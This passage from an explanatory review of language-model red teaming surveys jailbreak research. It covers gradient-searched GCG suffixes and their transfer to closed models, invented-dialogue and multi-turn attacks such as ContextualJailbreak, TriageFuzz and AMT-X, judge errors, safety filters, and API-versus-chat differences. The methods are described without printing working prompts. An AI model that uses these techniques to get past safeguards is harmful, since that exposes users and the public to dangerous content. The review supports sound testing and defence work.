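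Neither formula applies to adaptive testing, because both assume that *p* stays constant. A red teamer who reads each refusal and revises the next prompt is trying to raise *p*. Forty adaptive tries may find a failure that 3,000 repetitions of the opening prompt would miss.

The judge's errors also accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as a success, then over 2,995 tries there is a 95% chance of at least one false success, even if the model refused every time. Someone therefore needs to read the supposed successes in a large sample. A judge that misses real successes makes the success rate look too low. If it catches only half of them, 100 recorded failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 6% instead of 3%.

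### How NIST and MITRE divide up access

NIST classifies attackers separately by what they know and what they can do. Their knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. For generative AI, NIST lists four capabilities: control of training data, query access (with or without extras such as log-probabilities), resource control (changing documents or web pages that the model will read) and model control (changing the model's parameters).

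A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model through an API has model control in NIST's sense but may know almost nothing about the model. A single scale from black-box to white-box has no obvious place for that customer, so it is useful to describe control and knowledge separately.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI, classifies access by how an attacker reaches the AI system. Its July 2026 release lists full access to the model, access through an inference API, access through a product or service that uses AI, and access to the physical environment where a system collects its data. MITRE warns that many applications share the same underlying model, so an attacker can look for jailbreaks through the API and then use them against those applications. This is one reason for a tester to study a model through its API before testing a shop's chatbot. The shop's system prompt and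 filters may still stop an attack that worked on the model through the API.

NIST and MITRE divide the four targets here differently. NIST's "query access" covers a hosted API, a chat interface and a custom application, while MITRE separates the API from the products. NIST treats control of outside content as a separate capability, whereas MITRE covers planted instructions under the technique of indirect prompt injection. Neither scheme has separate access categories for ChatGPT's website and a shop's support bot, and neither defines query access by how many queries an attacker can make.

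MITRE lists four ways to craft adversarial inputs: white-box optimization, black-box optimization, transfer from a substitute model, and manual modification. It says black-box optimization is generally less effective than white-box optimization and needs more queries, and that the victim may be monitoring the API. MITRE tags these entries "Predictive AI", meaning systems such as classifiers, so they don't officially cover chatbots. For language models, it has entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The jailbreak entry covers both prompting and changing the model's weights, which require completely different access.

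### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

MITRE rates each technique's maturity as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Of those four ways to craft an input, only manual modification is rated "realized". The ratings fit the argument about machine-learning security in general in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where some industry attendees kept saying that "real attackers guess".

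Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for attacks that used gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages by their count, though NIST's account of the same case gives 4,600. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller set that looked like deliberate evasion, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, all simple techniques that predate deep learning.

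NIST's other real-world cases look similar. ID.me, which checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or other people's photos. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers face whole systems, of which the model is one component. Their case study, Facebook's spam detection, has four layers. The upper ones aim to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system doesn't respond at once, and a spammer may never find out which layer caught the message, so an algorithm that needs a score after every attempt won't work there.

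"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" objects to using query counts to measure the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms. Of 88 adversarial machine-learning papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. For a red team that works by hand, hours may be a better measure than queries.

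This evidence comes from phishing and spam detectors and predates the public release of ChatGPT. A chatbot replies within seconds and often explains its refusals, so its attackers get far more feedback than a spammer does. The absence of known gradient attacks is also weak evidence that attackers don't use gradients, since an incident report may describe the harm without explaining how the attacker found the input. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may be happening even though nobody can prove it yet, and they call for forensic research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients for evasion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence.

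### Why researchers still study stronger attackers

Defenders have to prepare for attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes this case with nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Several seemed strong because they made gradients useless to standard attacks, but inputs that fooled the classifiers still existed. Attacks designed for those defences got past seven of the nine. According to NIST, researchers in the field often test a defence against weak attackers and publish it, and stronger attacks then break it.

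If a chatbot resists forty hand-written jailbreaks, its filter may block the underlying request, or it may only recognise the phrasing of well-known jailbreaks. An adaptive attack can help distinguish the two. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

An attacker may also benefit from gradients without computing any. Once a researcher publishes a prompt that a gradient search found on an open model, anyone can paste it into a chat window. That user would look like one of Apruzzese's simple attackers, but somebody needed the model's weights to find the prompt. The same search may also work without gradients, though less efficiently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that attackers lack gradients by assuming that a realistic attacker would follow much the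 same procedure as GCG, but try random changes and keep the best.

Much of this is compatible with what Apruzzese and colleagues recommend. They don't dismiss the research they criticise, and they accept that any attack will succeed given enough resources. But they object that researchers rarely consider whether a real attacker would spend those resources. They also value defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

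Which attacker a tester should simulate depends on what the tester wants to learn. To find out what customers are likely to get from a shop's chatbot, a tester can use manual prompts and long conversations in the shop's chat window, and report the number of tries and the hours spent. To claim that the underlying model won't produce something dangerous, the tester needs to use the strongest attack the available access permits. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should get more access.

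## Attack experiments on local models and hosted APIs

Researchers often use local models to develop new attacks, and some then try the finished attack on closed models through a hosted API. They may call the whole procedure "black-box" even when part of it needed a model's weights or a conversation history that the tester had made up.

### Gradient search and its transfer to closed models

GCG, the gradient-guided attack introduced earlier, scores each suffix it tries (the string of tokens added to the request) with a quantity called the loss:

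L(*s*) = −Σₜ ln p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *s* is the suffix, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens the attacker wants at the start of the answer. A lower loss means the model is more likely to start with those tokens. If the model gives three such tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.02 and the model starts with them 36% of the time.

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows a million single-token swaps, far too many to run through the model in every round. The gradient estimates the effect of all of them at once. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG still has to test some of the swaps on the model. An attacker who wants one suffix for many requests, or for several models, minimizes the sum of the losses.

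Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They claimed that suffixes found on open models also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT. Later tests have had more mixed results.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,200 GCG suffixes on a small version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The search built each suffix for a single harmful request. The researchers then combined every suffix with each of 741 requests, which made nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on at least 2% of the requests, including ones they weren't built for, but their strength varied widely. A tester who tries one published suffix and gets a refusal may have picked a weak one. Sending that many prompts to an API would cost about $10,700 at the Opus 5.5 prices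 used earlier, and the provider might ban the account before the test finished.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved version of GCG. The researchers built one suffix on Vicuna-7B, an open model, using 25 requests and 500 rounds of search, then sent it unchanged to four closed models, all of which are now old. It succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, possibly because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. On GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, it did better than GCG, but success rates were still low.

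Transfer can also fail between two versions of one model. *Snare* (2026) compares open models with copies fine-tuned using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. Suffixes built on one version almost never worked on the other. This fine-tuning was a defence designed to disrupt suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may have a smaller effect. Still, a tester can't assume that a suffix built on an open model will work on a company's customized version of it.

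### Other uses of local access

A local model also lets researchers send far more attacks than a provider would probably accept. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write attacks by rewarding it when an attack worked on another open model. Their training set contained 36,220 instructions, each asking for an attack with a particular goal. The trained model also wrote better attacks for goals left out of its training. The researchers used only the targets' replies, so the work still counts as black-box testing.

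Researchers may also stay with local models for legal reasons. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) covers Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many altered copies of a prompt and counts a success if any of them works. Its researchers used only open-weight models, because frontier models were beyond their computing budget and proprietary models' terms of service ruled out the experiment. Contrary to earlier papers, they found that success doesn't rise with the number of tries along one fixed curve. In a set of 400 prompts, the few hardest determine how success rises at very large numbers of tries. Extrapolating from a hundred tries to a million is therefore risky, even on a model the researcher fully controls.

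Some API experiments relied on access that providers have since reduced, such as the prompt log-probabilities that Hayase and colleagues used in their search, or prefill, which newer Claude models reject. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes* found that, on a local model, GCG suffixes made prefill more effective than random suffixes did. The title of Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper states its result: *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A tester can check that result on a hosted model only where the provider still sells fine-tuning.

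### Invented conversations replayed on closed models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for whole conversations that jailbreak a target model. An attacker model writes a dialogue, including replies the target never gave, and ends it with the harmful request. The software sends the dialogue to the target in one API call. A judge model scores the answer from 0, a full refusal, to 5, a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The attacker model receives the judge's scores and comments before it writes the next dialogue.

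The researchers ran the search against four open models on 50 tasks from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, with up to 100 attempts per task. They counted a response as a success if it scored 4 or more, which means it gave nearly complete instructions. The search succeeded on every task with three of the models and on 90% with gpt-oss-120B, the larger of two open-weight models from OpenAI. With gpt-oss-120B, plain requests succeeded on none of the tasks and human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 8%.

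The number of attempts mattered most on that model. Attacks succeeded on 40% of the tasks within ten attempts per task, and on 74% within fifty. On Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, they succeeded on every task within ten.

The researchers then took 40 dialogues that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

| Closed model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Full refusal |
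|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 40 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 | 2 | 25 |

The gap between the Claude models and the others is too large to be chance. With 40 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and from about 9% to 32% for Opus 4.7. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's safety training. But they assume that a provider may run filters unknown to the tester, and their experiment doesn't show whether a refusal came from a filter or the model.

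The 70% for GPT-5 is the success rate of dialogues that had already earned the top score on another model, not the share of harmful tasks on which GPT-5 would fail. The paper describes GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and the others as coming from a different model family than gpt-oss-120B, but OpenAI makes gpt-oss-120B as well as the two GPT models. Similarities between OpenAI's models could explain part of their results, but not Gemini's 70%. The paper also used gpt-oss-120B as the judge, both during the search and for the final scores, so any quirk in its scoring could have affected the attacks as well as the results.

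Each dialogue also got only one scored reply from each closed model, so an attacker who can retry and adapt would probably do better. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues cite Jargon, another 2026 attack, which reportedly succeeded at least 90% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when researchers optimized it directly on each model.

### Twenty-five queries and a second model

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that many automated attacks assume an attacker can send hundreds of queries, but providers limit traffic and may suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks. Their method, TriageFuzz, uses a local model to identify the words in a prompt that are most likely to trigger a refusal. An attacker model then rewrites those words and mostly leaves the rest unchanged.

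This attack can work on a closed model only if different models refuse similar prompts. The researchers tested this by ranking the same prompts by how strongly each of several open models leaned towards refusing them. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Replacing the local model with another changed the attack's success rate by only a few percentage points.

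On Gemma 7B, TriageFuzz succeeded on 90% of the requests within 18 queries each, while the best competing black-box method needed 62. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded within 25 queries on three closed models. PAIR, the strongest competitor on those models, uses an attacker model to rewrite the prompt based on each reply.

| Closed model | PAIR | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 94% |
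| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 80.5% |

All three targets date from 2024 or earlier. The 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 17.5% for Opus 4.7 are not comparable, so they do not show whether Claude has become harder to jailbreak. TriageFuzz had 25 tries per request, while *ContextualJailbreak* replayed each attack once without adapting it, and the two used different judges.

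GCG succeeded on no more than 3% of requests within 25 queries on any of the six open models in the study. It came last even though it had the most information about the target, because it uses its queries on small token swaps. This result doesn't show that GCG is weak against a local model, where nobody limits the number of queries.

### An adaptive conversation

Crescendo, described earlier, adapts each message to the last reply. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides such an attack into five stages, from general conversation to a request for the complete answer. After each reply, an attacker model rates how much the target refused, helped and disclosed. These ratings determine whether the software moves to the next stage and what kind of message it sends.

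The researchers tested six models through commercial APIs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They tried seven harmful goals on each model and ran the full set of 42 attacks three times. Each conversation could last up to 15 turns. Between 97.6% and 100% of the attacks succeeded under a lenient standard, but only 66.7% to 78.6% did under a strict one. The strict standard requires an answer that is complete, contains real values and gives steps someone could follow. The lenient standard requires only one of these.

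A panel of three small models produced these scores. In a pilot with 34 human-labelled answers, the panel wrongly flagged 5 of the 14 harmless ones (about 36%). One panel member, Gemma 3 12B, was also one of the six targets. The study used only one goal per category, so its results are weak evidence about any particular kind of harm. Its biological-weapons goal was worded as a question for a safety assessment, which probably made refusal less likely.

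The panel's scores also guided the attack. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates are therefore an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. A real attacker could also run a judge, but wouldn't have the one that decides the final result.

### When the server keeps the conversation

All three papers describe their attacks as black-box, and none of the attacks reads the closed models' weights or internal activity. The attacks differ in what the tester needs to send, and that determines which parts would still work in a chat interface, where the provider's server assembles the conversation.

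| Experiment | What the target's interface had to accept | What a chat user could repeat | What a chat user would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | A tester's system message and invented assistant replies | Pasting the dialogue as one long message | The role labels on each turn |
| Chen and colleagues | One ordinary message at a time | The whole search, by hand | Temperature zero |
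| Shen and colleagues | The full transcript, sent again at every turn | The adaptive conversation | Free deletion of failed turns |

*ContextualJailbreak* loses the most when the server stores the conversation, because its dialogues rely on the API accepting the tester's version of the model's earlier replies. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) identifies the same dependence in a simpler attack, which uses an invented history and works because the service keeps no record of its own. A server that stores the real conversation doesn't need to accept the user's version.

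Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also tested the same dialogues flattened into a single user message. Averaged over their four open models, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 73.5%. At a score of 5, it fell from 90% to 29%. The role labels therefore helped a great deal, but the comparison probably exaggerates their effect, because the search developed the dialogues in the labelled format and kept the ones that worked in it. A search that used single messages from the start might have found text that worked better in that format. The researchers report no such test on the closed models, so their results don't show how well the flattened dialogues would work on GPT-5 or Claude, or on the chat products built on them.

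*Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) claims that a user of a web interface can get much the same effect by imitating earlier turns inside an ordinary message. Whether this works must depend on how strictly the product separates the user's text from the real turns, and that can vary between products and change without notice. A chat user can also try to reach the same point through a real conversation, as Crescendo does. On the open models, Crescendo succeeded on 56% to 78% of the tasks when success meant a score of 4 or more, but on only 8% to 24% when it meant a score of 5.

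TriageFuzz sends ordinary messages and needs to know only whether each one succeeded, since the local model does all the ranking. A person could type 25 messages in under an hour. The attack is black-box only in its access to the target, because the tester also needs the local model's weights and the hardware to run it, which in this study was a graphics card with 96 GB of memory. The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model, so a chat user would see more variation between tries.

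Shen and colleagues say that AMT-X applies to any conversational service built on a language model, including chatbots, assistants and agents. They reason that the target needs no memory because the attacker resends the transcript every turn. In a consumer chat product, however, the user can add only the next message.

Most of AMT-X would also work in a chat window, because the stages, the ratings and the judge all run on the tester's side. Conversations in the third run averaged between 1.3 and 4.7 turns, depending on the model, which is short enough to type. But when a message fails badly in the later stages, the software removes that turn from the transcript, so the refusal isn't part of the target's later input. In a chat window, the refusal stays in the conversation and is included in the input at every later turn. Some products let users edit an earlier message, which may have a similar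 effect to removing the turn. Otherwise the tester has to open a new chat and repeat the turns that went well, and may get different replies. The paper doesn't report how much of the success depended on deleting the failed turns.

### How much the judge decides

These experiments used different judges, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks on three open models in several ways. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a 96.0% success rate for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. A judge model that followed detailed scoring instructions gave a rate of 2.7% for the same kind of attack. Presumably most of the replies contained neither a standard refusal nor anything harmful.

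When Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts each attack got and how those attempts were arranged, two of the attacks swapped places in the ranking. They recommend that papers give every attack the same number of replies and report how often a model fails under repeated attempts.

Better judges exist, but researchers haven't agreed on one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated judging methods on the same human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model wherever a method needs one. JADES did best overall, and the judges from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another benchmark, also did well. None of the three attack experiments above used JADES, so even their careful comparisons hold only within each paper.

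A judge can also refuse to grade an answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly where the attack had worked. Of the 197 refusals under the study's most fluent attacker, 152 were successful attacks. Counting all 197 as failures would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. Testers should therefore have any unscored answers checked, since these may include the worst ones.

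### Adding safety filters

*AMT-X* ran its 42 attacks on models without added moderation, as many other studies do. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, instead ran known jailbreaks through a full pipeline, with one filter on the input and another on the output. They found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of the filters they tested. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice, but that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless messages alone. However, a particular product may not use the filter that detects a given attack, so the result may overstate how well products are protected.

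*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests safeguards individually. Without any safeguard, its most fluent attacker succeeded on 74% of attempts. A guard model, a separate language model trained to spot harmful text, reduced this to 3%. Five of the six other safeguards, including a prompt that reminds the model to refuse, made no clear difference.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) reports a larger benefit from protective prompts, which cut the success rate of an attack called GALA from 89.6% to 60.8%. The two studies' results may differ because *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* started each attack from prompts that had worked on the undefended model and then kept searching against the defended one. In both studies, attacks still succeeded most of the time, so a protective prompt alone is a weak defence.

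How well a filter works depends on the kind of attack. GCG suffixes often look like gibberish, so they are readily flagged by a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is. TriageFuzz writes normal sentences, and the same kind of filter lowered its success rate by less than 3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some of the characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. With 25 queries, SmoothLLM lowered TriageFuzz's success rate from 96% to 81% on Gemma 7B and from 94.5% to 68% on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, also reduced the attack's success but didn't stop it.

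These results don't show how to convert an attack's success rate on a bare model into its success rate on a product. A provider might describe either the guard model that left 3% or the prompt that left 60.8% as a "filter" or "protection", and outsiders usually don't know which one it uses.

### From a controlled comparison to a live product

Researchers who control the setup can change one part of an attack and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues ran TriageFuzz again with the local model's guidance switched off, so the software chose at random which words to rewrite. Success rose more slowly on all three models they tried. This is good evidence that the guidance causes the improvement, at least on those models.

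Shen and colleagues also varied the length of the attack. When they stopped it after the second of its five stages, 28.6% of the attacks met the lenient standard. The rate was 35.7% after the third stage and 97.6% after the fourth, the same as for the full attack. A tester who stops before the fourth stage would therefore miss most of the failures, although each figure comes from a single run of 42 attacks. The researchers suggest that limits on conversation length might protect a product, but they haven't tested any.

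A live product allows few comparisons of this kind. If an attack works through GPT-5's API and fails in ChatGPT, the tester can't remove the differences between the two one at a time to find the cause. An API test can also understate the product's risk, since it may leave out features such as web search and memory.

None of the three attack papers reports a success rate from a consumer chat app. *AMT-X* comes closest, because its researchers based the five stages on attacks they had carried out by hand against deployed assistants with access to tools, before they automated anything. They reported the problems to the providers, who fixed them. The paper withholds the names of the services and the details of the attacks. It reports that the attacks worked on real products, but not how many attempts failed.

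## The same model through an API and through a chat interface

Researchers can check how well API results carry over to a chat product by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the answers. Six studies from 2026 do this in some form. They cover accuracy, caution, flattery and the encouragement of delusions, and their results differ on whether the API or the chat product behaves worse. None used jailbreaks, so they are only indirectly relevant to red teaming.

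Chat answers are much harder to collect than API answers, because a chat website is designed for a person typing. Some researchers wrote software that operates the website through a browser. Others pasted every prompt by hand, which kept their samples small.

### Accuracy on benchmark questions

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled comparison, reported in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They tested seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Each system answered 1,458 prompts from nine benchmarks, five times through the API and five times in chat.

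The researchers collected the chat answers with browser software and eleven paid accounts between March and May 2026. They asked every question in a new chat, with memory and other personalization switched off. They also switched off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. The software waited until all the browser sessions and API connections were ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so an update between two collection dates couldn't create a false difference between the chat and API answers.

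They sent at most 150 queries in any three-hour window and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. At that pace, running all the prompts five times on one system takes about six days.

The table gives average scores across the seven systems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 98.7% | 97.0% |
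| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Sycophancy (a higher score means less) | 79.1% | 67.2% |

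On average, the seven systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Every system scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Without the sycophancy test, the average gap is about 2.4 points.

AITA uses posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a flipped version that reverses the moral position, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in chat, the largest gap in the study. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the next largest gap, falling from 94% to 75% on WinoGrande.

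The API and chat interface showed a statistically clear gap in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. The API did better in 40 of these, and chat did better in the other two, both of which involved GPT-5.3 Instant.

Chat answers were also less repeatable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in chat. The rate was 5.6 and 3.9 points lower in chat for the two ChatGPT systems, and no more than 1.6 points lower for any of the other five.

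A tester comparing two models may find that one is better through the API and the other is better in chat. The correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order. Large differences between models carried over to chat, but small ones often didn't. On MMLU, where all the systems scored within a few points of each other, the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96.

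### What web search changes

Chat products often search the web before they answer. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this, whereas Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant with search on and off, both through the API and in ChatGPT. They used 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, for a total of 4,812 answers.

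They collected all the data within one week. Their automated browser paused between requests and used ChatGPT without logging in, so account settings and stored memories could not affect the answers.

| Accuracy | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

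Search lowered accuracy everywhere, but the API's accuracy fell most on SafetyBench, where chat scored higher than the API once both used search. A tester who compares a plain API call with a chat product that searches is therefore changing both the interface and the use of search.

Encarnación and colleagues also checked how much of the difference between API and chat was random variation. On SafetyBench with search off, two API runs of the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, two chat runs 8.2%, and an API run and a chat run 10.3%. The interfaces did differ, but most of the disagreement between them would also have appeared between two chat runs. Researchers who collect only one answer from each interface can't separate the interface difference from random variation.

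Even when the API and chat gave the same answer, their responses could look very different to a user. With search off, 39% of the API's SafetyBench answers contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% in chat. With search on, only 4% of the web pages that the model cited for a question appeared in both its API and chat answers.

Both studies tested GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ with search off and under the same API name. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored higher through chat (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). Encarnación and colleagues found that it scored lower through chat (79.1%) than through the API (81.9%), although that gap was not quite statistically significant. The two teams drew different samples of questions, and one used Enterprise accounts while the other used no account. Either difference could explain the disagreement. A gap of two or three points in one study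 is weak evidence of whether chat or the API will score higher in the next.

### Trying to recreate the chat product through the API

If the gap came from settings that API callers control, a tester could copy the chat product's settings and keep using the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with published texts purported to be the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These texts may be incomplete or out of date.

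Adding them lowered agreement between API runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% in chat. But the accuracy gap between the API and the chat product barely changed, shrinking from 6.5 points to 6.4 on a measure that counts differences in either direction. The hidden system prompt may therefore explain why chat answers vary more, but probably not why more of them are wrong.

The researchers then varied temperature and top_p on four models, and none of the changes made a significant difference to accuracy. Changing how much the models reasoned mattered in only one of eight tests, where it changed the score by about two points.

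This second experiment used only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the average gaps were about two points and one point. It didn't include WinoGrande or the sycophancy test, which had the largest gaps. The sampling settings could still matter on those tests, though it seems unlikely that temperature would double Haiku's sycophancy. A tester can't repeat the experiment on the newest Claude models, which reject non-default sampling settings.

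### Questions about suicide

Chat products can look much better than APIs where a wrong answer is dangerous. For *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 30 prompts that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. In February and March 2026, they sent each prompt 100 times through the API and 100 times through the public chat interface of each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, collecting 30,000 answers.

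A language model then classified the answers with their sources hidden. An answer counted as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, referrals to a crisis service and general safety advice didn't count.

| Share of direct answers | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High-risk prompts | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high-risk prompts | 24.8% | 4.6% |

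The 77.4% is not a failure rate, because a direct answer may be appropriate for a low-risk question. The result for very high-risk prompts is more worrying, because the APIs gave direct answers more than five times as often as the chat products.

Cantor and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.09, which seems to imply an even larger gap. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Based on the overall percentages, the odds of a direct answer in chat are about half those through the API. The 0.09 comes from a statistical model that accounts for the chatbot and the level of risk. It is presumably so much smaller because some prompts almost always get a direct answer and others almost never do, and these prompts shrink the difference in the overall percentages. The percentages are the better guide to how often chat users get a direct answer.

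A hundred repetitions give a good estimate for each prompt, but there were only 30 prompts. The size of the gap also varied by chatbot, so the averages don't describe any one product.

### Sensitive statements and judges that disagree

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also reports that chat products are more cautious, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers wrote 100 statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive subjects such as crime. They sent each one to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through each model's API and once through its chat website, and collected 400 answers.

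The team had planned to automate the browser, but couldn't submit queries that way and got a message about protection against denial-of-service attacks. A researcher instead entered the prompts and saved the answers by hand during one week in October 2025.

For each pair of answers, three sets of judges decided which was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or cautious. The human judges were two of the paper's authors, who worked together. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs they judged more moderated in chat and how many through the API. They judged the rest equal.

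| Judge | Gemini: chat | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: chat | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Every judge found more moderation in chat than through the API. But the differences found by the humans and GPT-4o could be due to chance, so the statistical case depends on Claude Haiku's judgments. Claude Haiku matched the human verdict on only 14 of the 100 ChatGPT pairs. Agreement between judges about moderation ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

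A fourth judge, a classifier trained to recognise censored answers, scored each answer separately. It found far more moderation in ChatGPT's chat answers (86%) than in its API answers (26%). For Gemini, it found somewhat less in chat (78%) than through the API (89%). Lipphardt and colleagues also tried to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety.

The length of the answers may have influenced the two language-model judges. ChatGPT's chat answers were about twice as long as its API answers, which left more room for the extra warnings and disclaimers that the judges' instructions listed as signs of moderation.

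The prompts also differed slightly. Each included an instruction telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. Through the API, the researchers put this instruction in the system prompt. In chat, they could only paste it into the user's message, below the provider's own hidden instructions. Models generally give the system prompt more authority, so the instruction may have had more influence through the API.

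Each prompt ran only once on each route, so random variation could also explain many of the differences between individual pairs. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that providers apply different content policies to developers and chat users. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but the researchers acknowledge that an outside test can't distinguish a deliberate policy from other causes.

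### Twenty turns with a simulated user

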